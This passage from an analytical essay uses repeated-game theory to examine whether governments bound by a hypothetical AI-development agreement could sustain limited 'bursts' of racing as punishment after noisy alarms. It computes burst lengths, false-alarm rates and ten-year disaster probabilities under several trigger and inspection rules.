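Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, questions whether the parties could switch to the better plan. In his theory, they will not switch to a new agreement that could later leave them wanting to make the same switch again.

By this reasoning, the two governments would not cancel a burst. After an alarm, both would like to skip the burst and restart the agreement under the old rules. But the restarted agreement would call for a burst after the next alarm, and they would want to skip that one too. If they foresee this, they know that the restarted agreement would not work.

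*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) develops a related test for games in which the players have equal bargaining power. Under this test, a player can object to a punishment only if another self-enforcing agreement would never, at any point, leave any player as badly off as the punishment would leave the objector now.

The seven-month burst comes very close to passing. To deter cheating in the monthly example, an alarm must lower each side's prospects by at least 4.7. If the trigger stays the same, no agreement in which both sides always act alike is worth more than 15.6 to each side, so at its worst moment it can't be worth more than 10.9. A seven-month burst reaches that limit. A 12-month burst would be worth only 7.5 to each side when it began, and either could object that seven months would be enough.

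The parties can also change the trigger. Earlier, that option seemed to favour permanent punishment after very extreme signals. The next table compares the worst moment under some of the earlier rules and one new rule.

| Distance of the trigger from the honest average | Length of punishment | Value in normal times | Value when the punishment starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 standard deviations | 7 months | 15.5 | 10.9 |
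| 1.88 | 8 months | 16.8 | 11.1 |
| 2.00 | 9 months | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| 2.50 | 18 months | 18.7 | 7.4 |
| 2.86 | For ever | 19.2 | 0 |

Permanent punishment has the highest value in normal times but the lowest at its worst moment, so a party facing it could point to the eight-month burst as a better alternative. No rule of this type can raise the value at the worst moment much above 11.2, which makes a burst of about eight months the easiest to defend in this example. If governments renegotiate as Abreu and colleagues suppose, they have a reason to prefer short bursts even if they are confident about the rate of false alarms.

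These figures cover only agreements that always treat the two sides alike. Abreu and colleagues proved that agreements passing their test must do so when players can see each other's actions, but governments relying on a noisy signal can't see them. If a signal pointed to the cheater, a one-sided penalty might have a better worst moment than any burst of racing. The test also assumes equal bargaining power, and the side with more chips might have more bargaining power.

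### What happens if they forgive once?

Green and Porter answer the objection by arguing that firms with a policy of forgiving low prices would all start to cheat. This argument is weaker against a single exception. If two governments cancelled one burst and both were certain that they would carry out the next, each would gain 4.7 and still have reason to comply. But both would know that they would have the same incentive to cancel at the next alarm, which would make that certainty hard to sustain.

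The length of the burst affects how much doubt the agreement can survive. Suppose the parties cancel a certain share of bursts at random, and everyone knows the share. The next table shows the highest share they can cancel while still deterring cheating in the monthly example, with the original trigger.

| Length of the burst | Largest share the parties can cancel |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.3% |
| 9 months | 19% |
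| 12 months | 35% |
| 24 months | 58% |
| For ever | 70% |

The seven-month burst deters cheating only if both sides are almost certain it will happen. If each side saw a 10% chance that the next burst would not happen, it would expect to lose 1.85 by cheating and gain 2. One cancellation could easily create that much doubt, so Green and Porter's reply holds here even for a single exception. A 12-month burst could still deter cheating despite the same doubt, but each side would also gain more by cancelling it, about 7 instead of 4.7.

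Real cartels have called off price wars, as the bromine producers did after 12 weeks in 1888 and after 6 weeks in 1902. But by then the producers had gone through part of the punishment, and neither suspect seems to have meant to cheat, so the episodes don't show that a cartel can forgive deliberate cheating without punishing it.

A burst clause could distinguish between two reasons for cancelling a burst. Cancelling because an inspection has cleared the suspect does little harm to deterrence, provided that a cheater would have failed the inspection. The inspection in effect gives both sides a better signal. Cancelling because both sides are sure that nobody would cheat, as the firms in Green and Porter's model always are, would do more harm, because a cheater could appeal to the same reasoning.

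There is little evidence on how people handle this conflict. *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti, 2016) tested it in the laboratory, using games with a noisy public signal in which efficiency conflicted with renegotiation-proofness. The leniency that Aoyagi and colleagues observed is only indirectly relevant, because a lenient rule that waits for more evidence can still deter cheating, whereas two governments that cancel a burst are setting aside a punishment their own rule already requires.

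### Is a short burst harder to call off?

In the monthly example, a punishment has to make each side lose at least 4.7 to deter cheating, however short it is. Each side would avoid that loss by cancelling the punishment. A harsh one-month punishment would therefore be as tempting to cancel as a seven-month burst, even though a shorter punishment seems easier to go through with.

A short burst leaves less time for talks. Saudi Arabia and Russia needed about five weeks to end their price war in 2020, and the bromine firms needed 6 weeks in one case and 12 in another, so a seven-month burst would give two governments plenty of time to negotiate. If both expected talks to end the burst after two months, it would deter cheating no better than a two-month burst. The expected loss from cheating would be 0.76, well below the gain of 2.

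Stopping early would be tempting for another reason. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, two level rivals will end a race only if it has not taken them too far past the safety threshold. Within that limit, both would rather stop now than later. If they had agreed to race for 0.1 time units, stopping halfway would be worth 0.375 to each of them and finishing the burst 0.352. A burst that both sides are willing to end on schedule is therefore one that both would like to end early. (This is an inference from the model, which does not cover fixed-length punishments.)

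The wording of the clause could make an early end harder to arrange. Suppose that signals during a burst have no consequences, as in Green and Porter's model, and that the two governments privately agree to stay within the limits anyway. The written agreement allows both to race in those months, so neither can punish the other for doing so. Each would therefore race in the last month. Expecting that, each would also race in the month before, and so on back to the first, just as restraint fails in an AI race with a known end date.

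According to Farrell and Maskin, the economist Geir Asheim made a similar point in 1989. A player can pretend to agree to cancel the punishment, cheat while the other cooperates, and then insist on the original rules, under which it did nothing wrong. Fear of this could keep both players from cancelling the punishment.

The governments could therefore cancel a burst safely only by amending the agreement to bring back its penalties early. If an amendment took longer than the burst, they could not do so in time. This is the clearest advantage of a short burst, and it would favour a formal treaty that is slow to change over an informal understanding.

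The illustrative clause, however, offers an easier way to avoid punishment, because it gives a suspect five days to explain suspicious figures. If neither government wanted a burst, they could accept a poor explanation and declare that there had been no alarm. To prevent this, the clause could leave the judgment to the inspectors, or to an outside body more willing to punish than the governments are. A payment by the violator would be less prone to this problem, because the side owed the money would not want to cancel it.

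## How much danger would false alarms add?

If a burst clause works, neither government cheats, so every burst follows a false alarm. A cartel loses some profit in each price war and carries on. Two governments would be running the race they had agreed to avoid, though neither had broken the agreement, and any of those bursts could end in disaster. The monthly example has so far left out this danger, which continues for as long as the agreement does.

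### Adding a disaster to the monthly example

Suppose, for illustration, that each month of a burst carries a 3% chance of a disaster that reduces all later payoffs to 0 for both sides, while months of restraint carry no such risk. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a regulator might cap existential risk at 1% per company per month, or about 3% per month for three frontier companies. They call this cap enormously high in one sense, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

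Let s = 0.97 be the chance of getting through one burst month. The parties survive a burst of T months with probability s^T, so the agreement is worth

V = c/(1 − δ + αδ(1 − (δs)^T)),

and cheating does not pay if

g ≤ δ(β − α)(1 − (δs)^T)V.

These are the earlier formulas with δs, about 0.92, in place of δ during the burst. With a four-month burst, the expected loss from cheating is 1.89, just below the gain of 2. With five months, it is 2.18. The shortest burst that deters cheating falls from seven months to five because the danger adds to the cheater's expected loss. If the cheater's own month of secret training carried the same 3% risk, four months would be enough.

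Joining the burst is still each side's best reply. In the restraint and racing table, a party that holds back while the other races loses 1. Even if holding back removed the whole 3% risk, it would save at most 0.43, which is 3% of the agreement's value of 14.4 and less than the loss of 1.

Honest parties go 20 months on average before a false alarm and then race for five months, so they race for a fifth of the time, or about 24 months in ten years. If each month of racing carries a 3% chance of disaster, the chance of a disaster in 24 months is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. Allowing for variation in the number of false alarms lowers this to about 50%.

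| Rule | Months of racing in ten years, if no disaster intervenes | Chance of a disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Five-month burst | 24 | 50% |
| Seven-month burst | 30 | 58% |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 94% |
| No agreement, racing throughout | 120 | 97% |

The burst is much safer than either alternative, but few governments would knowingly sign an agreement with an even chance of disaster within a decade. The value V barely reflects this danger. It is 15.17 with the five-month burst, compared with 15.55 for the seven-month burst when there was no danger. The difference is small because the formula discounts distant disasters heavily and gives disaster and racing forever the same value, 0.

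### Fear shortens a burst, but real danger doesn't make it safer

Now suppose each government also counts a disaster as a loss of 120, six times what the agreement would be worth without false alarms. A one-month burst is then enough to deter cheating, and the chance of a disaster in ten years drops to 16%. But a government that fears a disaster this much might refuse to join the burst. If holding back while the other raced reduced the monthly risk by even 0.8 percentage points, it would do better to hold back, and the threat of a burst would no longer be credible.

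A higher monthly risk also shortens the burst, but it makes each false alarm more dangerous. If each burst month carried a 30% chance of disaster, one month would again be enough, without any extra fear. Each false alarm would then carry a 30% risk, compared with 14% for five months at 3% a month, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 82%.

### When the alarm comes

The example gives every burst month the same risk, but the risk would probably grow as AI became more capable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control.

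Both numbers come from Lifland and colleagues, who offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger arises in the second half of the capability range, which takes only about the last three months at full speed. These are scenario inputs, not estimates, but they are useful for seeing how much the timing of a burst could matter.

Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance of disaster corresponds to a hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. About a quarter of that falls in the first 15 months. Spread over five three-month bursts, that quarter gives each burst a hazard of 0.07, or about a 7% chance of disaster. The remaining 1.04 falls in the last three months, which carry about a 65% chance.

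The next table breaks this down using Gan's formulas. The last column repeats the calculation for a total risk of 25%. Gan notes that one group of forecasters estimated that probability of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%.

| Months of the takeoff in which both sides race | Chance of disaster if the whole takeoff carries 75% | If the whole takeoff carries 25% |
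|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 4–6 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 7–9 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 10–12 | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| 13–15 | 17% | 3.7% |
| 16–18 | 65% | 20% |

A three-month burst could thus be nearly 40 times as dangerous at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Even with a total risk of 25%, a single false alarm in the last three months would create a one-in-five chance of disaster. That burst would also take both sides to the end of the takeoff, so the time limit would not prevent any further racing.

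A year of restraint before the burst would help if the parties used it for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a year of such research at the usual rate cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. The 65% would then fall to about 31% if development went at the original pace. But computing power quadruples during that year, which doubles the speed of research, so the parties would make the same progress in about half the time. A burst that still lasted three months would run past the end of the scenario.

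The danger also continues after the burst, because half of the hazard in Gan's scenario comes from having a model of a given capability and the other half from advancing to a stronger one. If both sides raced in months 13 to 15 and then paused, the first three months of the pause would carry a further 13% risk, nearly as much as the burst itself. The monthly example omits this risk because it counts only the burst months.

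A clause could allow bursts only while the expected hazard stayed below a ceiling. Gan uses a ceiling of 0.049 a month for all companies together, which a full-speed takeoff passes after 13.1 months. After that, the parties could no longer threaten each other with bursts and would need another penalty to enforce the agreement. They would also have to agree on the size of the hazard, which depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this.

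### Four ways to reduce the danger

The parties could look for better signals, inspect before they punish, demand stronger evidence or match the burst to the evidence. The next table applies each option to the monthly example with its 3% risk. The calculations for the two stricter triggers again assume that the signal follows a bell curve.

| Change to the example | False alarms per month | Alarms per month of cheating | Shortest sufficient burst | Months of racing in ten years | Chance of a disaster in ten years |
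|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 5 months | 24 | 50% |
| Half as many false alarms | 2.5% | 50% | 4 months | 11 | 27% |
| Better detection of cheating | 5% | 80% | 3 months | 15 | 37% |
| Second inspection | 1% | 45% | 4 months | 5 | 12% |
| Trigger at 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 36% | 6 months | 14 | 33% |
| Trigger at 2.5 standard deviations | 0.6% | 20% | 11 months | 7 | 18% |
| Short burst for weak evidence, long for strong | 5% | 50% | 2 or 8 months | 14 | 34% |

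Better signals make the agreement safer without weakening it, but they cost money and require the parties to give up some secrecy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. Several layers would reduce false alarms most if their errors had different causes, because two reports based on the same faulty list of chips would repeat the same mistake.

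Some alarms would correctly detect a breach that poses little danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a proxy for safety, because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to judge directly whether a system is safe. A government could exceed such a limit with a harmless model, and the burst of racing that followed would be more dangerous than the breach.

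### A second inspection

In the table, inspectors follow up every suspicious signal before a burst can start. They clear an honest party 80% of the time and a cheater 10% of the time. This cuts false alarms from 5% to 1% but detection only from 50% to 45%. It lowers the ten-year risk more than any other change in the table.

The drawback is that an inspection takes time. If it took a month and a cheater could keep training meanwhile, the gain from cheating could double to 4. The burst would then have to last ten months, and the ten-year risk would be about 25%, still half the original figure. An inspection need not take that long with the 24-hour access in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but if the only evidence is a shortfall of a thousand chips, inspectors won't know where to look.

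### A stricter standard of proof

Raising the trigger from 1.64 to 2.5 standard deviations cuts the ten-year risk from 50% to 18%, even though each burst lasts more than twice as long. But a cheater who kept training would set off the alarm after five months on average instead of two. An 11-month burst might also be hard to end, since it exceeds the 7.3-month limit for level rivals in the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model.

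*Test-then-Punish* gives a formula for the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. For the running score in its continual version, the players choose γ, the highest chance they will accept of ever punishing an honest player. If a player departs from the agreement by an amount ε in every period, the average time to detection is at most

10 ln(1/γ)/ε² + K/ε⁵,

where K does not depend on γ. Lowering γ from 5% to 1% increases the first term by 54%. Halving the size of the breach makes the first term four times as large and the second 32 times.

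In the monthly example, a running score with γ at 5% would take about five months on average to catch a party that cheated from the start, compared with two months for the original trigger. That may be too slow late in an agreement, when the response window in *Agreements Have a Clock* has shrunk to 5.7 months.

The score also does little to deter brief cheating. A party that cheated only in the first month would raise its chance of ever being punished by about 7 percentage points. Even if the punishment were a permanent race, the expected loss would be at most 1.4, less than the gain of 2. *Test-then-Punish* therefore proves its result for this version only against players who cheat in the same way in every period.

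The batch version also deters irregular cheating. But for two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 10%, the formula that guarantees this requires batches of more than a million periods, which is too long to be useful to governments that receive one report a month. Each batch also brings a new chance of error, so if the agreed behaviour involves some randomness, as it does in the model, honest players are certain to be punished eventually.

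In both versions the punishment is permanent. If racing carried a constant monthly risk of disaster, a permanent race would eventually end in one. Bursts of racing of fixed length would delay a disaster but not prevent it if every month brought a new chance of a false alarm and the bursts stayed equally dangerous. The continual version with γ at 5% largely avoids this problem, because honest parties would have at most a 5% chance of ever entering the race, and therefore at most a 5% chance of a disaster from it. For parties that fear a disaster above all, this could justify the slower detection, provided they had another way to deter brief cheating.

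### Matching the burst to the evidence

The parties could also respond to weak evidence with a short burst of racing and to strong evidence with a long one. In the last row of the table, a signal between 1.64 and 2.5 standard deviations leads to two months of racing, and a more extreme signal leads to eight. The ten-year risk is 34%, which is lower than with a single five-month burst but almost twice as high as under the stricter trigger, which ignores weak evidence. About seven in eight false alarms are weak, and each still leads to two dangerous months. The advantages are that the longest burst is three months shorter than under the stricter trigger, and a cheater sets off an alarm as quickly as in the original example.

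A less intense burst would make each false alarm more dangerous. It would punish a cheater less each month, so it would have to last longer to deter cheating, and the extra months would add more risk than the lower intensity removed. Suppose the parties raced at half strength, so that each got 0.5 a month instead of 0 and the monthly risk of disaster was 1.5% instead of 3%. The burst would have to last 14 months instead of five, and each false alarm would carry a 19% chance of disaster instead of 14%.
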